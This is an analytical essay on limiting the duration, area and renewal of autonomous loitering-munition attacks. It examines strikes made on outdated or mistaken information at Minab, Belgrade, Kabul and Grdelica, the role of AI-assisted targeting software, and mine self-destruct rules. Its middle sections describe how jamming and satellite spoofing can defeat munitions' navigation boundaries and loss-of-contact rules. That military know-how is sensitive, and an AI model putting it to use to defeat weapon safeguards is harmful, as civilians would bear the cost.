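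These forms work better together. The commander could set a period based on the fact most likely to change first, subtract the age of the information, and program the munitions to stop earlier if they detect certain events. The timer would still end the attack if nobody noticed the event or the message did not get through. States that cannot agree on a number could at least require commanders to record which facts they relied on, when someone last confirmed them and why the chosen period was short enough. In the running example, such a record would have shown at 10:00 that the pictures of the road were already two hours old.

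## Strikes made on outdated information

In the running example, the pictures of the road were two hours old at launch. Investigators and reporters have documented strikes in which the information was years old, and others in which it was correct until the last few seconds. A time limit can only prevent errors that arise between authorization and strike, so it matters when the information became wrong. Because people chose the specific target in all these cases, they show how human judgments become outdated, but not how autonomous weapons perform.

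### Minab, 2026: a record about nine years out of date

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab while children were in class. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the dead at 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children. The intended target was a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

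Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base on one site. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to CNN coverage cited in Xinhua's *US Struck Iranian Girls' School Because Commanders Ignored Outdated-Intelligence Warnings* (Yuan, 2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An image from December 2025 shows people playing in the yard. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

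Both databases that the US military used for targeting carried a notice that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Yuan reports that senior commanders ignored the notice for the sake of speed. The Pentagon's leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts had time to update the information on only the most threatening ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They did not update the information on many lower-priority sites, some of which was ten years old.

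It makes sense to update records of mobile targets first, but records of fixed sites also become outdated over long periods. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of fixed sites change use each year. After ten years without an update, a given record has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of being wrong. A commander who attacks 100 such sites without checking them should expect to hit about ten that are no longer what the records describe. Even a rate of change too low to notice from one year to the next can produce many errors in a large opening attack.

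The pace of the strikes made it harder to check targets. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared the list beforehand, so the time for reviewing each target was not limited to 86 seconds. But the US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. One person spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have needed 250 hours.

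Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. Planners had entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and recommending targets, and it came out as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the software was at fault, saying there was no evidence of this and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data". Torpey notes that after the strike Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have reportedly found some anomalies. This suggests that software could have performed a check that some users wrongly assumed was already happening, though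 it doesn't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

The Pentagon had still not published its own findings by 26 November, so the account of what went wrong inside the military rests largely on unnamed officials. Investigators submitted the findings to Central Command in April, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One US official said the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. In October, DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that officials would hold the findings until after the November elections.

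The most recent published finding by an official body is from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to do everything feasible to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, Shalev reports. They also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

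Most of the proposed limits would have done little to protect the school. A time limit on the attack would have made little difference because, even if the missiles flew for an hour, builders had finished separating the school from the base about nine years earlier. A rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature would probably have allowed the strike, because the record described a military base. But a ban on strikes where civilians are present, or a maximum age for target information, would have required someone to look at a recent picture. The notices in the databases came close to such a rule, but commanders overrode them, so software or a superior officer would need to enforce it. Enforcement would mean striking fewer targets on the first day, when surprise is most valuable, and some of the sites left standing might be able to fire back.

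The school would probably have been empty if the strike had happened at night. Choosing the hour of an attack is different from limiting its duration, and it can save lives even when the attacker is wrong about the target.

### Belgrade, 1999: checks that repeated the error

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. US Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering explained the error to the Chinese government in June, and CIA director George Tenet explained it to Congress in July.

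According to these accounts, CIA officers had the agency's street address but not its location. They estimated it from the house numbers on nearby streets, using two commercial maps from 1989 and 1996 and a US government map from 1997. This method may help someone find a building on foot, but it is unsuitable for aiming a bomb. The resulting belief that the building was the agency's headquarters was wrong from the start rather than outdated.

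The embassy had moved to that part of the city in 1996, but the databases that planners used to check for protected buildings still did not have its new location. When the planners checked the coordinates, they found no protected building there. Later reviewers missed the mistake because they relied on the same outdated data.

Current information about the location of the new Chinese embassy in Belgrade was easy to find. American diplomats had visited it, and Tenet acknowledged that some officials knew where it was, but nobody consulted them about the target. Before the strike, one intelligence officer doubted that the building was the Yugoslav procurement agency and told colleagues so, but it stayed on the target list. These details come from the US government, which carried out the strike, and China did not accept its explanation. If they are accurate, the planners mostly needed a check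 that did not depend on their own databases, such as a telephone call to someone who had been to the embassy.

The bomber that struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 flew about 15 hours from Missouri. A shorter flight would not have prevented the mistake, because the embassy had moved three years earlier and the targeting information was already outdated at takeoff.

An advance authorization can also rely on outdated information. A commander might program loitering munitions to stay a safe distance from every hospital and clinic on the map. If a clinic opened last year and the map is two years old, the munitions can attack a tank just outside it while obeying every limit the commander set. Even if the authorized area is small, someone still has to check it against a newer source.

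### Kabul, 2021: a wrong judgment and a late change

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later they followed one with drones for about eight hours. At 4:53 p.m. a drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car in the courtyard of a house. The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization.

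The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reported on the strike in November 2021. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of the law of war. The strike team had followed the wrong Corolla. Once they believed it belonged to the attackers, they interpreted ordinary events, such as the handover of a computer bag, to fit that belief.

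The belief that the car was a threat was false from the start. Time limits are based on the idea that a judgment becomes less reliable as it gets older, but the team in Kabul apparently became more confident over the eight hours, even while receiving new pictures. More video did not correct the error because the same people interpreted it with the same idea in mind. Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias. One such procedure would be to have someone who has not followed the case argue that the car is harmless. An authorization that lapsed after two hours might have given such a person a chance to ask questions, unless the team simply extended it.

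The team also wrongly assessed that there were no children in the compound. Said found that the video showed a child there two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss unless one was looking. Ahmadi's relatives told reporters that children had run out to greet the car as it came home. CNN reported at the time that the CIA had warned, only seconds before impact, that civilians were present, possibly including children inside the car.

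In this case the facts changed at the end of the operation, so an earlier assessment that the courtyard was clear would have been worthless by the time of the strike. But the information needed to correct it was already on the screen. To use it, the team would have needed someone whose only task was to look for civilians and who had the authority to stop the launch. A rule against striking inside residential compounds would also have prevented the deaths, even if no one had noticed a child.

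Such a rule can also put people at risk. The driver was innocent, but the team believed that the car might carry explosives to a crowded airport, where many people had died three days earlier. If they had been right, waiting for it to reach open ground might have led to more deaths than the strike did. Said concluded that the team acted on an honest belief, which explains why they did not wait. The urgency depended entirely on the original identification.

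### A train on the bridge

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit it. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge and hit the train again. At least ten people died.

NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said the train had appeared on the crew's screen less than a second before the first impact. NATO later admitted that the cockpit video it had shown the press ran faster than real time. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that even on a critic's longer estimate, the person guiding the bomb had probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

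The judgment that the bridge was clear may have been correct when the bomb was released, but it was wrong within seconds. No practical time limit could have prevented the first hit, because a bomb takes time to fall. Checking a railway timetable or posting a spotter further up the line might have prevented it.

The second bomb is different because the crew knew by then that there was a train, and the facts behind the original decision had plainly changed. A limit of one strike before a new decision would have required them to consider whether cutting the line was still worth the danger to the passengers. They were free to consider this anyway, but their order was to destroy the bridge, which was still standing. The committee members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in releasing the second bomb, but they recommended no investigation.

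### Evidence from many strikes

Larry Lewis, who worked for years on civilian casualties at CNA, used classified military data to compare air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. The study, reported in 2013, found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties, even though drones can watch a place for hours. This does not show that watching for longer is harmful, because the two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and Lewis thought better training for drone crews could help. But together with the Kabul strike, it is a good reason not to treat recent video as proof that a judgment is correct.

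Lewis told Newsweek in November 2026 that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". O'Connor also quotes Lewis's warning that AI could speed up such errors if it simply copies existing tasks. Lewis sees the biggest risk as a failure to check the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

In December 2021 the New York Times published an investigation, led by Azmat Khan, of the US air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. It drew on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Khan and colleagues also visited nearly 100 strike sites. Mistaking civilians for fighters was a major factor in 17% of the incidents there, and those incidents accounted for almost a third of the deaths and injuries. The sites were not a random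 sample, so these shares may not hold for the whole air war.

The causes listed in such studies do not clearly separate outdated information from other errors. "Misidentification" could mean that the attackers relied on an old report, as in Minab, or that they misread a current picture, as in Kabul. A failure to detect civilians could mean that a family was indoors all along or that it arrived a minute before the bomb. Some of the US-led coalition's casualty reports do record that civilians entered the target area after the weapon was released. But nobody seems to have sorted a large sample of strikes by when the attackers' beliefs became false, which would be necessary to estimate how many deaths a time limit might prevent.

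Investigators would often struggle to reconstruct that moment. A 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute reviewed 228 American military investigations from 2002 to 2015 and found that investigators had visited the site in only 16% of them. Video alone may not show whether a family had lived in a house for years or had taken shelter there that morning.

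These data are also subject to selection bias, because people investigate strikes that killed civilians. If a missile launched on a ten-year-old record hits a working base, the strike is not included, so the data cannot show how often old information leads to harm. The 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war might provide a better sample if analysts compared the age of each record with what was actually at the site. That is unlikely to happen soon, since the findings on even a single school are still secret.

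### Which errors a shorter authorization prevents

The table sorts the errors by when the belief became false. The last column covers only the case where the period between authorization and strike is shorter and no new information arrives.

| Strike | Mistaken belief | When it became false | Would a shorter period have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | The building belonged to a base | About nine years before | No |
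| Belgrade | The building was the procurement agency | It was never true | No |
| Belgrade | No embassy stood there | Three years before | No |
| Kabul | The driver was an attacker | It was never true | No |
| Kabul | No children were near the car | Probably minutes before | Only if it was a matter of minutes |
| Grdelica, first bomb | No train was on the bridge | Seconds before impact | Not in practice |

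Opponents of fixed time limits can fairly point out that a limit of an hour or two would not clearly have prevented any of the six errors. Four of the beliefs were already false when someone approved the strike, and only a fresh check from a good source could have corrected them. The other two became false so late that only someone watching in the final moments could have noticed, and even that person might have missed the change.

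But this is partly to be expected when people choose specific targets. The crew over the Grdelica gorge attacked within moments of assessing the bridge, and the team in Kabul watched the car until the launch, so there was little time for anything to change unobserved. The targets in Minab and Belgrade could not move. The loitering munitions in the running example leave two hours for such changes. The children in Kabul probably reached the car within a few minutes, so two hours would give civilians many more chances to arrive.

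The four strikes therefore support a limit on duration only indirectly, by showing how quickly people can arrive. They are much stronger evidence for checking the information before activation and for using a second source that can contradict the first.

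## Expiry, recall and renewal

An order that limits a munition to two hours inside a set area cannot by itself stop one that is already in the air. An onboard mechanism or a radio command has to do that. A munition that has stopped searching still carries a live warhead, so the commander also has to decide where it goes next. If there are still tanks to find after two hours, someone may want to extend the authorization.

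### What stops a munition

| Mechanism | What triggers it | What the munition does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | A set time since launch | Stops selecting targets | It starts late, or starts again after a power failure |
| Navigation boundary | The munition's estimated position reaches the edge of the box | Turns back | The estimate is wrong |
| Loss-of-contact rule | No valid signal for a set period | Returns, shuts down or carries on, depending on its settings | The enemy jams the link to trigger it, or fakes the signal to prevent it |
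| Operator recall | A command | Breaks off the search or the dive | The command comes too late or does not get through |
| Self-destruction | The timer, a command or another trigger | Explodes | The fuse fails, or people are nearby |
| Self-deactivation | A battery or other essential part runs out | Stops working, but keeps its explosive | The part lasts longer than expected |

A timer runs without any outside signal, so jamming cannot affect it. Engineers still have to decide whether its errors should make the munition stop early or late. American scatterable mines, which aircraft or artillery spread over the ground, self-destruct between 80% and 100% of the way through the set time, according to an Army manual quoted in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office. A mine set for four hours may go off after 3 hours 12 minutes. On the same principle, some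 of the commander's munitions would stop after 96 minutes, so that none continued past two hours. Limiting the fuel can serve as a crude backup. If the munitions can fly for six hours, a failed timer could give them four extra hours over the road, but with fuel for only two and a quarter hours, they would come down soon after the deadline.

A navigation boundary depends on how accurately the munition estimates its own position. If the enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition may have to estimate its position from its airspeed and heading. If the wind then differs by 5 metres per second from what the software assumes, the error grows by 300 metres a minute and would use up a 300-metre margin inside the boundary in one minute. A good aircraft inertial system, which calculates position from measured acceleration and rotation, drifts by very roughly one nautical mile an hour and would use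 up the same margin in about ten minutes. Software could widen the margin as the possible error grows, and end the search once the error is too large.

When the enemy jams the satellite signal, the receiver can detect the loss. Spoofing, in which the enemy transmits a false signal, is more dangerous because the munition may be over a village three kilometres outside the box while its calculated position is inside. One defence is to compare the satellite position with the inertial one and end the search if they differ by more than inertial drift can explain.

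Recall works much better for ending a search than for stopping a strike, because it depends on the radio link and the operator's reaction time. If an operator needs 15 seconds to see a car, decide and press the button, and the munition needs another five to pull away, the operator has to notice the car at the start of a 20-second dive to stop the strike.

After expiry or recall, an unused munition can return to its launch site, self-destruct or self-deactivate, and each option carries different risks. If the launch site is 40 km from the authorized area and the munition flies at 160 km/h, the commander has to reserve 15 minutes of fuel for the return, and the launch crew has to handle an armed munition. Self-destruction avoids this, but fragments may fall on a road unless the munition first flies somewhere empty, which requires working navigation. Self-deactivation causes no explosion, but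 a child may find the warhead. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW protocol on mines, also defines self-neutralization, in which an automatic mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it.

### One hour, 30 days and 120 days

States first agreed on a numerical expiry rule for weapons of this kind in 1907, when the eighth Hague Convention prohibited unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them. Because the hour ran from the loss of control rather than from the laying of the mine, the rule resembles a modern loss-of-contact rule more than a timer. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes once they had missed their mark.

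The convention was weaker than these rules suggest. States that did not yet have such mines only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and they promised only to do their utmost to make anchored mines still in place harmless within a limited time. The rules applied only if every state in the war was a party. The article *1907 Hague Convention VIII* finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since. The convention also does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetic field or noise instead of to contact. It did, however, influence the customary law on sea mines.

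The 1996 protocol requires anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means to be designed so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

Of 1,000 activated mines, up to 100 may therefore remain active after the first deadline and one after the second. If 100 do remain active, the backup has to disable at least 99 of them, which is hard to achieve if the same cold weather or faulty batch of parts can make both mechanisms fail. If all 1,000 mines stayed active for the first 30 days and 100 of them for the 90 days between the deadlines, there would be 30,000 mine-days before the first deadline and 9,000 after it. Almost a quarter of the total exposure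 would then come after the main timer should have ended it, and the standard would still be met.

The protocol lets armies replace the timer with supervision. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need not meet these rates if they lie in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. Mines that throw fragments in one direction may go unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that laid them stays right beside them and soldiers keep civilians out. But if the enemy drives the guards away, the army no longer has to fence or guard the mines, even though they stay active. Supervision by radio has the same weakness, since the enemy can end it at any time.

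The protocol gives no figures for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. They must have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible", and the backup should disable the mine when it no longer serves its military purpose. The ICRC's position paper uses almost the same words for autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, but leaves out the phrase about feasibility. Tying expiry to the purpose is sensible, but a battery runs down at the same rate whether or not the enemy has called off a counter-attack. Someone has to guess at launch how long the purpose will last, and engineers can then build in that period.

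### What deminers found in Kuwait

The United States used about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set for four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense said the timers were 99.99% reliable and the backup, a battery that runs down within 120 days, was over 99.999% reliable. At the stated timer reliability, about 12 mines would have failed to self-destruct. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported finding 1,977 mines that had failed to do so.

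This is about 1.7% of all the mines used, even if there were none in the other sectors or in Iraq. It is much closer than the official rate to the estimate in the Army's field manual, which put failures at 2% to 5%, or between 2,360 and 5,900 mines.

The contractor's count of 1,977 mines includes 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but American forces reported firing only 432 of that type, so either the deminers misidentified some or the military's records were incomplete. The remaining 1,231 are still about 100 times as many as the official rate implies. DOD (2004) objected that the auditors had confused mines with other unexploded ordnance and so exaggerated the failure rate. That objection has some merit for the report's discussion of dangerous ground in general, but it does not explain the 1,977 mines, because the contractor counted them separately from about 118,000 unexploded bomblets.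 The department gave GAO no alternative figures, and its own project manager had visited the clearance work and judged the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

The official rate came from a proving ground, where tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years left no live ones. But Army manuals warn that these mines become less reliable on sand, slopes, snow and hard surfaces, and in Kuwait the wind kept burying mines and uncovering them again. The ICRC has asked states to keep the requirement in the expert group's text that autonomous weapons be tested in realistic and variable environments. Kuwait is a good reason for those tests to include the mechanisms that are supposed to switch the weapons off.

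A mine that fails may not be able to explode. In a test of another system, the Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but only one was a dud that could still explode, and 24 had never armed. The mines in Kuwait may have met the treaty's standard too. Even a 5% failure rate is within the 10% allowed, and most of the batteries should have been dead by the time the deminers arrived, in which case few if any of the mines would still have functioned as mines. The deminers still treated them as dangerous, and some said they had seen mines apparently explode by themselves more than a year after the war. In another test, an anti-tank mine did not respond to its intended trigger but went off when someone picked it up and shook it.

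Unreliable expiry also hinders the forces that use the weapons. After the war, American officers reported that commanders had been reluctant to lay mines where their own troops might later have to go. Disposal teams normally waited 22 days, one and a half times the longest timer setting, before approaching a dud of one common type. A commander who doubts that the loitering munitions will stop on time would have to keep friendly troops out of the box for longer than two hours, and would lose some of the ground the attack was meant to open.

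### Why expiry was not enough for most states

In 1997 most states banned anti-personnel mines altogether because, according to the ICRC, they considered the 1996 limits an insufficient answer to the mines' indiscriminate effects. Those limits had many gaps, including the exemption for fenced areas and the right to defer the new standards for up to nine years. Even if every timer had worked, a mine set to expire after 15 days would have been as dangerous to a farmer as to a soldier until then.

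The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) traces the remaining problem to the process by which the weapon triggers a strike that its user did not specifically choose. A time limit shortens the period in which this can happen but does not change the process. Opponents of strict new rules could answer that, unlike landmines, the loitering munitions do not lie in the ground for months and are triggered by something more specific than a footstep. Both points are fair, although they depend on the target profile as much as on the timer. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the ban on anti-personnel mines because, given the threat from Russia, they now consider the military disadvantage of giving up these mines too great.

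The position paper applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. The ICRC holds that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. A timer set for two hours will not stop the munitions when families reach the road after forty minutes, so the commander must still watch for such changes, as far as feasible, and use any available means of recall. These features matter when the commander chooses a weapon, because the law may in some circumstances require a weapon that someone can quickly deactivate rather than one that nobody can stop.

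### When the link fails

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link 40 minutes into the attack. If the munitions stop, the enemy has found a way to switch them off, and the tanks get through. If they continue, they operate for another 80 minutes on a judgment that nobody can correct. A rule that always stopped them when the link failed would also remove a main reason for having autonomous weapons.

The 1907 rule for drifting mines was a compromise that let them stay armed for up to an hour after control was lost. A similar grace period could apply to the munitions. In the model used earlier for time limits, a commander who accepted a 5% risk that at least one supporting fact was no longer true could rely on the facts for 28 minutes under average conditions, but for only about three minutes during heavy fighting. Those times would be the longest acceptable grace periods if an officer had confirmed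 the facts just before the link failed.

Radio links also fail for harmless reasons, such as a hill in the way. Suppose a munition loses contact ten times in a flight, and the interruptions are exponentially distributed with an average length of one minute. About 5% of them would last longer than three minutes, so with a three-minute grace period around 40% of flights would end early without any jamming. A five-minute grace period would reduce this to about 7%, but in heavy fighting there would be about an 8% risk that a fact the authorization relied on was no longer true by the end of the five minutes. With a 28-minute grace period, almost no flight would end early. Grace periods therefore add little risk in quiet conditions and more in the conditions where they matter most, unless the force has better radios.

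Some options fall between stopping and continuing. The munitions could hold their fire while out of contact and resume when the link returns. This would have little effect on the attack if the interruption is short, but would amount to stopping if the enemy keeps jamming. The permission could also narrow while contact is lost, so that the munitions might strike only in the half of the box where nobody lives, or only vehicles with an active air-defence radar. The commander would then be relying on the facts least likely to have changed.

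The consequences of stopping differ greatly from weapon to weapon. If a ship's gun switched itself off whenever the ship lost radio contact with headquarters, the next missile could kill the crew. Sailors on board can also supervise the gun without a radio. The munitions have no crew, so stopping them means losing at most the munitions and the chance to hit the tanks. That chance may matter a lot to the soldiers whom the tanks are about to attack, which is a reason to decide before launch whether the munitions should stop when they lose contact, rather than leave it to the manufacturer's default setting.

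The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 says that states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. A weapon that relied on recall alone would satisfy this wording, although jamming could make recall useless. So would a weapon with only a timer, even if a recall link would have been easy to add. The ICRC's version is stricter, since it accepts automatic expiry alone only where supervision is not feasible. A still stricter rule would require both in every weapon that might lose its link, because recall lets operators respond to unexpected events and a timer still works when recall does not.

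### Renewal is more than resetting the timer

At 11:50 in the running example, the munitions have ten minutes left and have made two strikes. An officer could press a button to extend the deadline by another two hours, but the pictures of the road would still date from 08:00 and would be six hours old by the new deadline. A renewal is a new human decision to extend the authorization after reassessing the facts, so it requires information that did not exist when the commander made the first decision.

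The commander would need new pictures of the road and the village, the current position of friendly troops, and confirmation from headquarters that no ceasefire is due and that stopping the tanks still matters. The commander would also need the results of the two strikes, because if one of them destroyed a bus, giving the munitions more time would repeat the mistake. Conditions for the sensors may also have changed, for example if smoke from the burning vehicles now covers the road.

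The operator at the video screen can supply some of this information, but probably not news of a ceasefire. In Kabul, the people who had followed the car for hours were also badly placed to question their own conclusions about it. Renewal should probably be decided by someone who has the authority to refuse it and who hears from at least one source that played no part in the original decision. If nobody makes that decision before the current period ends, the munitions should stop. The length of any new period should depend on the new facts. Two hours may have been reasonable in the morning but much too long after the first explosions have brought people onto the road.

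Renewal also requires someone to know which authorizations are still running. *Amended Protocol II* requires armies to record the number and types of remotely delivered mines, when they were laid, and their self-destruction periods. An officer taking over a shift would need the same details about the munitions, and the facts on which the first decision relied. Units can easily neglect such records in war. In the Gulf War, they did not always report, record or mark minefields when they needed to, and years later the U.S. Army could not tell GAO whether it had laid two minefields or none.

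### When renewal becomes routine

Short periods with frequent renewals ensure that a mistake lasts only until the next check, but they require more work. A two-hour attack needs four renewals with a 28-minute limit and 39 with a three-minute limit. If a proper check takes two minutes and one officer looks after five groups of munitions, the checks take ten minutes out of every 28 in quiet conditions. In heavy fighting, the same ten minutes of checks would be needed every three minutes. That would take at least four officers, since one officer would have only 36 seconds for each group.

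Frequent checks do not make up for poor ones. A careful check might have a 10% chance of missing that civilians have moved onto the road. If a hurried check has an 80% chance of missing it, four in a row have a 41% chance (0.8⁴), assuming the checks are independent. In practice the figure is likely to be higher, because an officer who overlooks a car in the shade of a tree at one check may well overlook it at the next.

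Research on attention gives some support to this worry. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Watching a quiet road on a screen is a similar task. Renewal is different because a request prompts the officer to look, and the officer has to make a judgment as well as detect things.

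The time pressure was closer in a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The soldiers operating it had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both of the jet's crew. They were approving one engagement, not extending an authorization period, but an officer with 36 seconds per group would depend just as heavily on what the software displayed. Nobody seems to have tested officers on renewing autonomous attacks. The nearest evidence may be Minab, where commanders overrode a standing notice to update the target information because they were in a hurry.

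Requiring regular clicks to renew an attack stops the munitions if the headquarters is destroyed or its staff have to flee, even if the operator clicks without thinking. An automatic signal would provide the same benefit without implying that anyone had reassessed the attack. A commander who cannot staff a proper check every three minutes could launch fewer groups at once, or choose targets and an area that remain safe to attack for longer.

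### Parameters that the software proposes or changes

Software could reduce the work by preparing the renewal. For example, if it had tracked the tanks leaving the box, it might propose a one-hour extension with the box moved three kilometres north. This could help because software can compare hundreds of new images with old ones faster than an officer can. But the officer may accept the proposal without checking it, and if the software has mistaken tractors for tanks, it will propose moving the box to where the tractors are. The expert group's draft asks states to mitigate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One way would be to show the officer the new images of the northern area before the proposal, and to require a reason for approving it as well as for rejecting it.

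The December draft says states should ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. The mention of learning is useful because a munition might stay within its authorized area and time limit while its target profile gradually widened to include lorries, which the commander had not authorized it to strike.

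The word "significantly" is the weak point. If the software enlarged the search area by 1% every minute to keep up with moving tanks, no single step would look significant, but after two hours the area would be 3.3 times its original size. Drafters could prevent this by requiring every change to be measured against what the human originally authorized. They could also let the software tighten the limits on its own, by stopping early or avoiding a street where it detects people, but require a human decision to loosen them.

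A strict rule would still leave open how wide the original parameters may be. A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It also records that, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood paragraph 36(d) not to preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized earlier, including for navigation and self-protection. This is reasonable for a munition that picks its own route around a hill inside the authorized area. But a commander could also authorize the software at launch to extend the search by two hours at a time, up to a total of six. Each extension would then fall within parameters that a human had approved, although nobody would have looked at the road again. This amounts to a six-hour authorization, and the commander has to be able to justify all six hours at launch.

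## Time, area and target limits in military policy and practice

Armed forces already limit how they use most of their autonomous weapons, with mines the main exception. According to the ICRC's 2025 account of practice, they generally use these weapons only against military objects, mostly where civilians are absent or excluded, and almost always with a human supervisor.

The ICRC gives no figures, and its source on supervised defensive systems is a 2015 working paper, so the account may describe older weapons better than the ones armies are now buying. The account also omits the ICRC's 2021 point that most of these weapons operate autonomously only for short periods, so the evidence from practice is weaker for the time limit than for the area and target limits.

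### Guns on ships and launchers on tanks

The Phalanx gun's limits on target type, area and number of shots come largely from its design and would exist without a written policy. Its radar searches for objects flying towards the ship at high speed, which few civilian objects do. The gun can reliably hit them only within about a mile, and a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at 4,500 rounds a minute. Sailors can also switch the gun to a mode in which they approve each engagement.

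The design sets no time limit, so a crew can leave the gun in automatic mode for as long as it expects an attack. This is less dangerous than a two-hour search for tanks, because the crew relies on the fact that anything approaching the ship so fast is probably a weapon, and that changes slowly at sea.

The Phalanx gun has still hit the wrong targets. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy radars. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, two or three miles away. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target, and the two crew members ejected. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's engagement area. The small area and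 the officer's supervision did not prevent the accident, because the officer misjudged whether the aircraft was still inside the area.

Active protection systems on tanks work in an even smaller space. Israel's Trophy, which first stopped a rocket in combat in 2011, tracks projectiles fired at the tank and, a short distance from the hull, destroys those that would hit it. A rocket fired from 150 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in half a second.

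The ICRC lists these systems among the weapons whose users can intervene and cancel an attack when necessary. But nobody can assess an individual interception in half a second, so the crew can only decide whether to have the system on while infantry or civilians are close to the tank. In Grounded Curiosity, Emily Defina suggests that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed, but a tank's protection system would then be too slow to do its job. The system's small area of operation and distinctive targets protect bystanders better than its supervisor can.

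### Orders that limit an authorization

The loitering munitions in the running example have no such natural limits, so the commander would have to rely on orders. Most relevant kinds of order are older than the debate on autonomous weapons. The table describes usual American and NATO practice, which varies between operations.

| Instrument | What it limits | Who sets it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
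| Rules of engagement | When forces may use force, and sometimes against what | The defence secretary or ministers, and in NATO operations the North Atlantic Council | The same authority. Commanders below it may usually tighten the rules but must ask to loosen them |
| Weapons control order | How freely air-defence crews may fire | The air-defence commander for the region | That commander or a delegate. Local commanders may usually only tighten it |
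| Engagement area or kill box | Where forces plan to fire, or may fire without further coordination | The commander responsible for the ground | The same commander, often at short notice |
| No-fire area | Where forces may not fire without special permission | The commander responsible for the ground | The headquarters that set it |
| Period of validity | When an order or area applies | The headquarters that issues the order | The same headquarters, by extending or cancelling it |

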